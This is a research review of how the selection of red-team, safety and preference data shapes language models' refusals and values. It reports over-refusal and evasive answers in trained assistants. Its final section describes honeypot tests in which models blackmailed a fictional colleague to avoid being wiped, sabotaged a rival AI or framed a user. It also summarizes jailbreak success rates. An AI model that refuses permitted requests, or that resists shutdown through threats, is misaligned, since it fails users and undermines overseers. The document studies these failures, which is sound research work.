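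The classifier rated 36% of the human adversaries' questions as offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of Gopher's original questions and at most 19% of those generated with reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues conclude that human and model attacks find different failures. They also warn that a biased generator will rarely produce questions on some topics, and that a biased classifier can miss a whole type of failure.

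### What selecting for success does

If a developer keeps only the attacks that succeed, the share of each kind of attack that is kept equals its success rate. Success depends on the target model as well as the attack, so the same attacks produce a different training set for each model.

For example, a team makes 1,000 direct requests for harmful help and 1,000 role-play attacks. Against an early model, 60% of the direct requests and 20% of the role-play attacks succeed, so direct requests make up 75% of the successful attacks. The team trains the model to refuse direct requests and tries the same 2,000 attacks again. Now 5% of the direct requests succeed, while the role-play attacks still succeed 20% of the time, so direct requests fall to 20% of the successful attacks.

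Neither set shows how often real users make such requests or how much harm each would do. The second set would also work poorly for training a new model from scratch, because it has few examples of the direct requests that the first model once failed on. The developer could avoid this by also keeping the older attacks, or by keeping failed attempts and recording which model each targeted.

In Anthropic's data, these differences seem large enough to matter. Among the five most common topics, attacks that sought unethical but non-violent behavior succeeded relatively often, and requests for advice on violence seemed to work better than attempts to elicit offensive language. Models trained with human feedback were harder to attack the larger they were, but the other types of model showed no such trend. A filter that keeps only successful attacks would therefore keep different ones depending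 on the target model's size and training.

Which conversations a filter keeps also depends on who rates them. Workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, but when three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, they and the original attackers often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that crowdworkers could tell whether instructions for making a bomb or a drug would work, so a filter based on crowdworkers' ratings could keep instructions that sound convincing but don't work.

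### How Constitutional AI works

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They replaced those labels with a constitution, a written list of principles. They wrote 16 principles for the supervised stage and 16 for the reinforcement learning stage, and describe their choice as fairly ad hoc.

1. Anthropic trained a helpful-only assistant on human judgments of helpfulness, with no judgments about harm.
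2. This assistant answered red-team prompts. Many of its answers were harmful. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app.
3. The assistant criticized its own response according to a principle drawn at random, then rewrote the response. In the wifi example, the revision called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The assistant repeated this step with newly drawn principles until each prompt had four revisions.
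4. Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. To preserve helpfulness, it added the helpful-only assistant's responses to ordinary prompts.
5. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each red-team prompt. A separate feedback model read a principle and chose between them, and its probability for each option became the label.
6. Anthropic trained a preference model on these comparisons, together with human comparisons for helpfulness.
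7. The fine-tuned model then trained with reinforcement learning to produce responses that the preference model scored highly.

The third step changes responses without removing any scenarios. A filter that accepted only harmless responses would have removed the prompts to which the helpful-only assistant always responded harmfully. Revising the responses keeps those prompts, but it also leaves bad revisions in the training data. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revised responses were generally less harmful than the originals.

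### Where the prompts came from

People wrote a minority of the red-team prompts at every stage.

| Stage | Red-team prompts by people | Red-team prompts by models | Helpfulness prompts by people | Helpfulness prompts by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and preference model | 42,496 | 140,335 | 135,296 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 42,496 | 631,477 | 135,296 | 474,300 |

Models wrote 77% of the red-team prompts for the first two stages and 94% of those for reinforcement learning. Each red-team prompt contributed four revisions to fine-tuning and each helpfulness prompt contributed two responses, so red-team prompts supplied about 73% of the examples. In reinforcement learning, red-team prompts made up 53% of the prompts and helpfulness prompts made up the rest.

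A pretrained model generated new red-team prompts modeled on a few examples. Bai and colleagues do not report filtering the results for quality, duplicates, topic or success. They may have done so, but nothing in their description suggests it. They also do not break the prompts down by topic, so readers cannot tell whether the generated prompts kept the crowdworkers' emphasis on insults and discrimination.

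Choosing the examples is also a form of selection. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an earlier Anthropic project that generated 369,000 prompts, using about ten "high-quality" human queries at a time as examples. The team's view of what counted as high quality could therefore have influenced far more prompts than the team read.

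The origin of the human-written red-team prompts is also partly unclear. Bai and colleagues say that the 42,496 prompts come from the collection that Ganguli and colleagues shared. But they count each user message as a separate prompt, and the interface asked for four exchanges per conversation, so the collection's 38,961 conversations should have supplied many more. Bai and colleagues do not say how they chose the prompts they used. Their total is close to the 42,000 red-team comparisons in the earlier project's first data set, all of which came from conversations with one model. If the prompts came from there, most of the human-written attacks were aimed at a single model's weaknesses.

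### Evasive answers and the labels behind them

The earlier assistant was trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. At one stage it gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, it recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Later versions still refused many reasonable questions. When asked for the best career path for a woman, one apologized and said it could not respond.

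Bai and colleagues attribute the assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers' labels. The crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, understandably, since an answer with no content can hardly be harmful. The preference model learned to score such answers highly, and the assistant learned to give them.

The way workers chose responses made this worse. They labeled the more harmful response, and the conversation then continued from it, so after the first exchange the data rarely showed a good response to a persistent attacker. Anthropic had hoped for an assistant that would act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and trying to talk the user out of it, but the comparisons mostly taught the assistant what to avoid.

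Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This suggests that the mix of scenarios contributed to the evasiveness, even if the labels started it. The evidence is weak, though, because the team published no before-and-after figures.

Constitutional AI changed the labels but used the same prompts in every reinforcement learning run, including the runs that relied on human labels for harm. The assistants trained with the constitution were "virtually never evasive", while the one trained on human labels often was. The reinforcement learning prompts cannot explain this difference. The labels are the most likely cause but not the only possible one, because the constitutional assistants started from the model trained on revisions, while the other started from a pretrained model. The two preference models were also trained on different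 sets of harm comparisons.

The study describes evasive answers and gives samples, but doesn't report how often they occurred. It reports which assistant crowdworkers preferred, but their instructions had also changed, and now told them to favor a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Some of the constitutional assistants' lead in harmlessness therefore reflects the new instructions.

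Other changes to the labels affected behavior. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 100%, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probability to between 40% and 60% helped. Too much reinforcement learning made the assistants harsh, or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive answers seemed to reduce these problems.

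### Varying the mix of prompts

The earlier project also used preference models to test the mix of prompts more systematically. The team kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of red-team comparisons from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Preference models trained entirely on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. A model that has learned to favor compliant answers will often choose them even when the request is harmful, while one that has learned to favor refusals will often choose them for harmless requests.

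An uneven mix hurt larger models less. In a related test, the team kept the data the same but gave errors on red-team comparisons ten times as much weight. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% for the largest (52 billion). This fits the theory that a shifted mix does less harm to a model with more capacity.

However, workers had judged helpfulness prompts and red-team prompts by different standards, so changing the mix of prompts also changed the mix of standards. The outcome measured was a preference model's accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of how an assistant behaves.

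### Over-refusal with correct labels

A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even if every label in its training data is right. Suppose the training set includes many harmful prompts that contain the word "kill", each with a suitable refusal, and no harmless prompts that contain it. The word alone then predicts refusal perfectly. This is the extreme case of the correlations that Gardner and colleagues studied.

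In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) produced this effect with prompts from Anthropic's collection. They drew 2,000 red-team questions at random, had GPT-3.5 write safe responses (mostly refusals) and reviewed the responses by hand. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned small open models on the result.

Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the models much less harmful, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But with 2,000 examples, about 9% of the training set, the main model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe questions that resembled unsafe ones. One such question is how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few harmless prompts of this kind, though they did not test that explanation.

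Those 50 questions came from an early version of *XSTest*, a test suite by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). The full suite has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ only slightly, for example by asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. It refused 24 of 25 prompts that placed something dangerous in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning the model reacts too strongly to particular words.

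Training data only partly caused the over-refusal. Removing Meta's system prompt, with no retraining, cut full refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14%. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt of a Mistral model raised full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%. A developer who measures over-refusal before and after filtering therefore needs to use the same system prompt both times.

In another experiment, Bianchi and colleagues changed the wording of the scenarios but kept the same kind of response. They trained some models on the original questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests rephrased as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. The topic and the desired behavior were the same in both sets, so this is fairly direct evidence that the form of the scenarios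 matters. A filter that happened to favor one phrasing could have a similar effect.

The models' stated opinions were a poor guide to their behavior. Even a model trained without safety examples usually rejected a hateful claim when asked whether it agreed, but it would still write an argument for the claim on request. A study that only asked models for their opinions would have missed the effect of the safety data.

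### Adding harmless look-alikes

Several 2026 studies, including one by López-Ávila and colleagues, tested whether harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can prevent over-refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the harmful half of the training data unchanged and in the same order, and added an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

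The study ran some versions with harmful prompts chosen for difficulty and others with harmful prompts chosen at random. For the larger of two models, with 8 billion parameters, the refusal rate on harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, depending on the test and the version. The refusal rate on plainly harmless prompts fell from about a third to about a sixth, but the share of real jailbreaks that succeeded rose modestly.

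| Model size | Choice of harmful prompts | Jailbreak success, harmful prompts only | Jailbreak success, look-alikes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Hardest | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 8 billion | Random | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| 3 billion | Hardest | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 3 billion | Random | 0.9% | 6.8% |

With look-alikes included, the hardest prompts gave better protection than random ones but left more over-refusal. Adding look-alikes cut refusals of jailbreak-style harmless prompts by 35 to 49 percentage points in the random versions, but by only 22 to 35 points in the hardest versions. Selecting for difficulty resembles selecting for attack success, so this is some evidence that filtering for successful attacks would make a model more cautious in general, as well as better at spotting attacks.

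The type of harmless prompt used in training can matter more than the number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted phrases that seemed to trigger refusals from harmful training prompts, then generated 248 harmless prompts containing those phrases. A comparison group trained on the same harmful data with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset. The matched prompts reduced over-refusal much more than the ordinary instructions did. With one training method, models trained on Alpaca refused harmless requests far more often, while models trained on the matched prompts kept such refusals much lower and still became safer.

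The proportion of harmless data doesn't easily explain this result, because the group with far more harmless data did worse. The result fits the account based on correlated words. Ordinary instructions seldom contain alarming phrases, so they do little to weaken the link between those phrases and refusal. A filter that removed harmless prompts because they looked suspicious would delete the examples that do weaken that link.

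More safety data does not always make a model safer either. *DataRx* (2026) mixed different amounts of safety data into fine-tuning on grade-school math problems. In general, more safety data made attacks less successful and increased refusals on XSTest. A small number of examples from one safety data set, Aegis, greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. *DataRx* proposes that the selected examples covered too few types of risk, so the model learned narrow patterns instead of a general boundary. The study did not test this by varying coverage while keeping the amount of data fixed.

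None of these experiments completely separates the effect of prompts from the effect of labels. A harmless prompt added to fine-tuning data comes with a helpful response, so the model sees more examples of compliance as well as more varied prompts. The comparison between 248 matched prompts and 22,000 ordinary ones comes closest, since both sets teach the model to comply and differ mainly in their prompts. Anthropic's earlier assistant was evasive mostly because of how workers labelled its responses, and better prompts would not have fixed this as long as workers rewarded empty answers. In the later studies, the choice of prompts alone can cause over-refusal.

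One-sided prompts can also bias the model used to filter training data. Bianchi and colleagues trained a small model to score harmfulness, using crowdworkers' ratings of Anthropic's red-team conversations. It rated ordinary helpful replies as harmful, apparently because its training data contained only conversations in which someone was attacking the assistant. Adding 2,000 ordinary helpful examples, labelled as harmless, corrected this. If a developer had used the first version to filter training data, it would have removed many helpful responses to harmless prompts, leaving the next model with even fewer examples of when not to refuse.

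## Open experiments with WildChat, Alpaca and Olmo

The studies of red-team data mostly measured whether a model refuses. Training data can also change a model's positions on contested questions such as immigration, and several teams have studied this with data sets and models that anyone can download. They compared whole data sets, reversed preference labels or trained on selected parts of a data set. None of them isolated the effect of filtering scenarios.

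### How to measure a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models through training. They started with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o rephrased the prompts as plain questions. The team sorted these into 22 topics and kept 11 on which people's values clearly differ, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o then discarded questions that did not raise a value-based issue with several sides. The team randomly selected 50 of the remaining questions from each topic, 550 in total.

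The model under test answers each question five times. GPT-4o reads each answer and assigns a probability to each of three stances: support, neutral and oppose. The model's score for stance s on topic T is

v(T, s) = average of p(s | question, answer, T),

taken over all questions on the topic and all five answers. If a model's support score on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 during training, it has drifted by 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

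The classifications seem reliable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers. But the labels are easy to misread. "Neutral" covers refusals to discuss a topic as well as balanced discussions. "Support" means support for whatever the topic names, which may be abortion, the death penalty or racism, so a high average across topics does not show whether a model leans left or right.

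### Where the two data sets come from

Bhatia and colleagues used two popular data sets for SFT. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and its English part supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca contains scenarios and responses that were both written by a model, and it supplied about 47,000 examples.

Alpaca builds on a method that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Instruct*:

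1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and an example.
2. The generator, GPT-3, read eight instructions and wrote new ones in the same vein. Six of the eight came from the seed tasks and two from its own earlier output.
3. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for each new instruction. For classification tasks it chose the answer first, because otherwise its inputs leaned toward one answer. When the task was to spot grammar errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.
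4. A filter dropped any instruction whose wording was too close to one already in the pool. The measure was ROUGE-L, which reflects how many words two texts share in the same order, and the limit was 0.7.
5. Other rules removed instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", which a text model can't handle, along with exact duplicates, inputs with conflicting answers, and instructions that were too long or too short.
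6. The surviving tasks joined the pool, and the process started again.

This produced 52,445 instructions. In a review of 200, 92% described a valid task but only 58% had an acceptable answer. No rule checked whether answers were correct or what opinions they expressed.

According to *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), the similarity rule's limit of 0.7 discards about half of the generated instructions. Because the rule compares wording rather than meaning, it can also discard an instruction that asks for the opposite of one already in the pool. "Write an argument for gun control" and "Write an argument against gun control" share five of their six words in the same order, so their similarity is 0.83. The rule drops whichever one the generator writes second, and the pool keeps only one side of the debate. *SeDi-Instruct* proposes a looser limit of 0.85, which would keep both. Wang and colleagues did not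 measure whether their rule changed the balance of opinions in the data.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) built *Alpaca* (2023) from the same 175 seed tasks with a simplified version of this pipeline. CRFM used a different OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as both generator and teacher.

### Models pick up the stance of their training data

Bhatia and colleagues estimated the stances in each data set by retrieving the examples closest in meaning to their 550 questions and having GPT-4o classify them. Of the retrieved examples, 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

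The team then examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. If that sample is typical, GPT-3.5 refused in about 45% of all the retrieved WildChat examples, which accounts for much of the data set's neutrality.

Models drifted in the direction of the data set they were trained on. On immigration, Llama-3-3B's neutral score rose by 38 percentage points after training on WildChat and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, its neutral score rose by only 1 point, while its support score rose by 15. The other models and topics followed the same general pattern. Neither data set was meant to teach opinions. Google DeepMind researchers have since reported that SFT plays a similarly large part in Gemini's safety behavior.

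This comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering. WildChat and Alpaca differ in who wrote the scenarios, which model (the teacher) wrote the responses, how many examples they contain and how their makers filtered them. The high share of refusals suggests that the teacher model is an important cause. Having the same teacher answer both sets of prompts would separate the teacher's influence from that of the scenarios, but Bhatia and colleagues did not run that test.

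### Why common preference data changed little

The next stage of training used preference data. Bhatia and colleagues took about 61,000 comparisons each from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection, and UltraFeedback, a large data set that rates several models' responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They tried three algorithms:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is reinforcement learning with a preference model and a KL penalty.
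- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the preference model. For each pair it minimizes −log σ(β(Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and Δ is the change in a response's log-probability since the start of this stage.
- Simple preference optimization (SIMPO) ignores the starting model. It compares the two responses' average log-probability per token and pushes the preferred one ahead by a fixed margin. Once the lead exceeds that margin, there is little left to learn.

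Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no" drift, which is fair for many of the results but too strong for some. On UltraFeedback, they report changes for three topics under each of three algorithms, and the neutral score fell by 5 to 24 points in all nine cases. SIMPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

They attribute the small changes to a low "value gap", meaning that in most pairs from either data set, the chosen and rejected responses take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in style, such as length or tone. All three algorithms learn from the difference between the two responses, so if both support immigration, that support adds equally to both scores and cancels out.

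The same filter could therefore matter in SFT but hardly matter in preference training. Suppose a curator removes most of the pairs in which both responses favor immigration. A model trained with SFT on the remaining chosen responses will see fewer pro-immigration answers, but a model that learns from the comparisons loses only examples that carried little information about whether to favor immigration.

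### Pairs that differ in stance

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built preference data with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics, and had a Qwen model write one response in favor of the topic and one against. They labeled the supportive response as preferred in one condition and the opposing response as preferred in the other. The prompts and responses stayed the same, so any difference between the two conditions comes from the labels.

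The table shows how much the rewarded stance rose in Llama-3-3B, in percentage points, depending on the SFT data it had trained on beforehand.

| SFT data | Topic | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SIMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| WildChat | Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| WildChat | Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| WildChat | Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
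| Alpaca | Abortion | Support | +11 | +41 | +14 |
| Alpaca | Abortion | Oppose | +35 | +68 | +7 |
| Alpaca | Immigration | Support | +7 | +28 | +6 |
| Alpaca | Immigration | Oppose | +37 | +26 | −2 |

When the value gap is large, preference training can clearly change a model's stances, and DPO often changed them a lot. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans toward and moves the model only partway toward others. Their results for Qwen-3-4B trained on WildChat fit this claim. Averaged over the 11 topics, rewarding support raised support by 44 points, while rewarding opposition raised opposition by 23. The corresponding increases for Llama-3-3B were 42 and 49 points, which do not fit the claim, although support had less room to rise.

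They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances learned in SFT because of its KL penalty. Weakening the penalty allowed more drift. But the conclusion holds only for the models trained on WildChat. When PPO rewarded opposition, Llama-3-3B's opposition rose by an average of 5 points after SFT on WildChat and 36 points after SFT on Alpaca. The penalty alone can't explain that difference, since the study lists only one penalty setting for its main PPO runs.

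One possible reason is that PPO learns from the model's own responses. A model trained on WildChat often declines to take a side, so it seldom produces an opposing answer for PPO to reward. The theory of repeated curation predicts something similar, because selection moves a model slowly when its outputs differ little in reward. If this is right, the choice of SFT data affects both where the model starts and how much later training can change it. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this idea. Their Alpaca drift figures for Qwen-3-4B and Llama-3-3B are identical, which looks like a copying error, so the result probably comes from only one of the two models.

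When comparing algorithms, Bhatia and colleagues used the recommended settings for each, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SIMPO. Some of DPO's larger effect may come from the higher learning rate.

### Choosing preference pairs by value

A developer can also search existing data for pairs of responses that express different values. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, pooled UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and two other preference data sets, and had a small model list the values that each response expressed. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs in which exactly one response expressed it and marked that response as preferred, reversing the original label where necessary.

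The counts help explain why the original data has so little effect on most values.

| Value | Pairs kept | Pairs in which the originally preferred response expressed the value |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 47% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 51% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 52% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 38% |
| Violence | 637 | 36% |

Even when two responses differed in a value, the original labels favored the response that showed it about half the time, so these differences mostly cancel out across the data set. The exceptions are deception and violence, which the labels tended to disfavor. The counts are approximate because human annotators confirmed the target value in about 77% of sampled responses overall, but in only 38% of those selected for empathy.

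Arora and colleagues used DPO to train eight models on each subset, then gave them 6,360 writing prompts about political issues. Training had a modest effect. In models that had only been pretrained, the average share of responses that expressed the target value rose from under 2% to between 5% and 11%. In models that had already been post-trained, it rose only from about 3% to about 4%. A system prompt asking for the value worked much better than training on those models, and combining the two raised the share by a further 3 to 6 percentage points.

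Training and prompting models to express one value also made them express others more often. Promoting creativity increased expressions of innovation, promoting justice increased expressions of fairness, and promoting empathy increased expressions of understanding. Promoting any of the 15 values led models to use more language that validated the user or claimed to share the user's feelings. On 500 harmful requests, promoting honesty, empathy, legality or privacy made models refuse more often, while promoting deception or violence made them refuse less often, and promoting creativity reduced refusals even further. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed these effects.

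It is hard to say how much of these side effects comes from selecting the data. To measure them, Arora and colleagues compared the original models with models that had both the training and the system prompt, so the prompt alone may have caused much of the change. The subsets also contain different scenarios. Pairs that differ in legality probably include more requests for illegal help than pairs that differ in humor, so a rise in refusals could come from the scenarios as well as from the value.

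The amount of data for a value was a poor predictor of how often that value appeared in responses. Justice had 3,590 pairs and appeared in about half or more of the responses, while curiosity had 15,758 pairs and appeared in at most a quarter. The test prompts may account for some of this gap, since political questions call for justice more naturally than for curiosity.

The results also depended on β, which sets the strength of DPO's regularization. With the system prompt in place, creativity appeared in 51% of responses when β was 0.01 and in 10% when it was 0.9. This fits the theory that a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues describe the opposite relationship in their DPO runs, and the difference has not yet been explained.

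### Olmo's values through training

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from Ai2, a research institute that publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter version to find out when its values change. After pretraining, this model went through SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO and finally reinforcement learning.

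The study measured values with about 44,000 questions, each forcing a choice between two of 265 values. A judge scored how far each response favored either value, and a statistical model with the same formula as a preference model turned the scores into a ranking. Such rankings predict new comparisons better for some models than for others. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (2026), they were right 62.4% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 88.1% of the time for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing.

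Olmo's values changed most during instruction SFT and DPO. Reasoning SFT changed them less, and reinforcement learning changed them least, perhaps because it rewarded only answers a program could check. Instruction SFT, which included dedicated safety data, moved safety-related values up the ranking. DPO moved them back down, and they had little priority in the final model.

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training usually changes little, but DPO had a large effect on Olmo. The likely reason is that Olmo's preference data, Dolci, has a value gap on safety. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found pairs in Dolci where the preferred response complies with an unsafe request. When they trained a Llama model on the same data, it too became less safe during DPO.

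### Training on half of the data

The Olmo study comes closest of these experiments to testing filtering. After instruction SFT, the team trained one copy of Olmo on all of WildChat and another on only the "safer" half. The second copy was safer. In a similar test using DPO on HH-Helpful, the helpfulness part of Anthropic's collection, training on the "less safe" half made Olmo less safe than training on all of it.

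In both tests, the team kept the half that agreed with the overall effect of the data set. The examples they removed had been pulling the model in the opposite direction. When the team kept only the opposing half, the changes in the model's values were smaller and harder to predict. A curator who removes the minority view from a data set may therefore change a model's values more than the number of deleted examples suggests.

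Deleting an example removed both a scenario and its response, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two mattered. The team also split the data by its estimated effect on safety. A filter for realism or quality would match that split much less closely, so its effect on values would probably be weaker.

Another run shows that labels favoring safety don't guarantee a safer model. Olmo became less safe after DPO on HH-Harmless, the part of Anthropic's collection about harm, even though the preferred responses in this data are safer than the rejected ones. According to the study, this happened because even the preferred responses were far less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. Comparing only the two responses in each pair would miss this problem.

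The direction of the change also matters. The team trained Olmo on a sample of 16,000 Dolci pairs, then on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The reversed labels, which favored safety, changed the model's values more than the original labels did. Olmo had just finished SFT that included safety data, so it was apparently easier to move it further toward safety than to undo what it had learned.

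### How much of the change is refusal

Many of the 265 values are tied to refusing. For example, the response that best expresses respect for intellectual property is often a refusal to copy something. A model that simply refuses less will therefore appear to change its position on many values at once.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tried to remove this confound by using new questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse. The link between changes in values and refusal weakened but did not disappear. The paper interprets this to mean that safety-related values tend to change together even when refusing is not an option.

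The same problem affects the results on WildChat. GPT-4o labels a refusal as neutral, so a model that learns to refuse questions about immigration looks as if it has moved toward a balanced view. A rise in the neutral score could mislead a developer who wanted balanced answers. Counting refusals as a fourth category would be a simple improvement.

### Predicting the change from the data

If developers could predict how a data set will change a model's values, they could compare filters without training a model for each one. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tried this as follows:

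1. For each pair in a preference data set, the team subtracted the model's internal activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen response. For SFT data, it compared the response in the data set with the one the model would have given by itself.
2. It used example responses to find a direction in the model's activations for each value.
3. It measured how far the examples pointed in that direction on average.
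4. It ranked the values by this average and compared the ranking with the changes it observed after training.

The team also tried two alternatives to activations: gradients, which indicate how training on an example would alter the model's activations, and text embeddings, which require no access to the model's internals.

Most predictions were better than chance. Activations worked better for DPO and embeddings for SFT. Embeddings failed on a set of buggy code that looked harmless but lowered some safety-related values when a model was trained on it. Activations did moderately well on that set. A 1% sample of the data gave similar predictions, so the information about values seems to be spread widely through these data sets.

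In a short paper on the same question, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), Sun, Conmy and Engels report the best-known figure, a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes during Olmo's DPO stage, where 1 would be a perfect match. But most of the change came from Olmo refusing less, and their method was probably detecting this one shift instead of many separate ones. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* calls its overall results "somewhat inconclusive" and suggests that its approximations may be too simple. The method also predicts only how the changes rank, not their size.

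Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a different target. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in Dolci's chosen responses than in its rejected ones. These differences accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group changed after DPO (R² = 0.9). But the test prompts came from Dolci, so the figure may be lower for unfamiliar scenarios.

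Predictions for particular kinds of scenario were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, often too little to produce a visible change, but some rare ones still had an effect. For example, Ai2 (2026) describes a cluster of fan-fiction prompts in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish nearby. After preference training, Olmo was more likely to write such stories. Standard tests of values would not have covered this change, and an average over the whole data set would have hidden it.

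## Anthropic's filtered ethical dilemmas

The open experiments mostly measured what models say. Anthropic has also measured what its Claude models do as agents, when they use email and other software to pursue a goal. The models did badly on some of these tests in 2025, and the company then tried several ways to improve its safety training data, including filtering model-written dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

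### The honeypot tests

A honeypot scenario is a contrived situation that tests whether a model will misbehave when given the chance. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model handles email at a fictional company and has the goal of serving American interests. The emails reveal that a colleague named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. The test measures how often the model threatens to expose the affair to save itself. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage a competing AI's research or to frame a user for serious crimes.

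Models from several developers failed the original tests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, while models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never have. (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the small, medium and large Claude models.) Most of the training-data experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

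### Why the models misbehaved

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded bad behavior, training for other abilities might have had a harmful side effect, or safety training might have failed to cover some kinds of situations. They now favor the third. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Without relevant training, a model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining, treat the scenario as the start of a dramatic story, and act as an AI in such a story would.

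Several results support this. When Anthropic ran a small version of its safety training on a Haiku-sized model, the misalignment rate fell slightly and then leveled off. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training applied only to the Claude character. Training a base model on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs helped, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

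Reinforcement learning on safety tasks did not make the problem worse, which is evidence against the idea that safety rewards had encouraged it. But these runs left out most other kinds of training, so they are weaker evidence against the second explanation.

### Filtering transcripts for good behavior

Anthropic first tried training on scenarios like those in the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to ships is about to compete with a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The model responded to the scenarios, and a judge model discarded the transcripts in which the first model chose the unethical option.

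Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens) cut its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%, even though each transcript showed a model turning down a temptation much like those in the tests.

Like other filters on responses, this one discarded scenarios, probably more of those the model most needed to practice on. Kutasov and colleagues do not report keep rates, so it is hard to say how much this mattered.

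Anthropic's researchers also tried selecting transcripts by their preference model score, which worked even less well. They believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in these settings. A filter can therefore have the same flaw that the filtered data is meant to correct.

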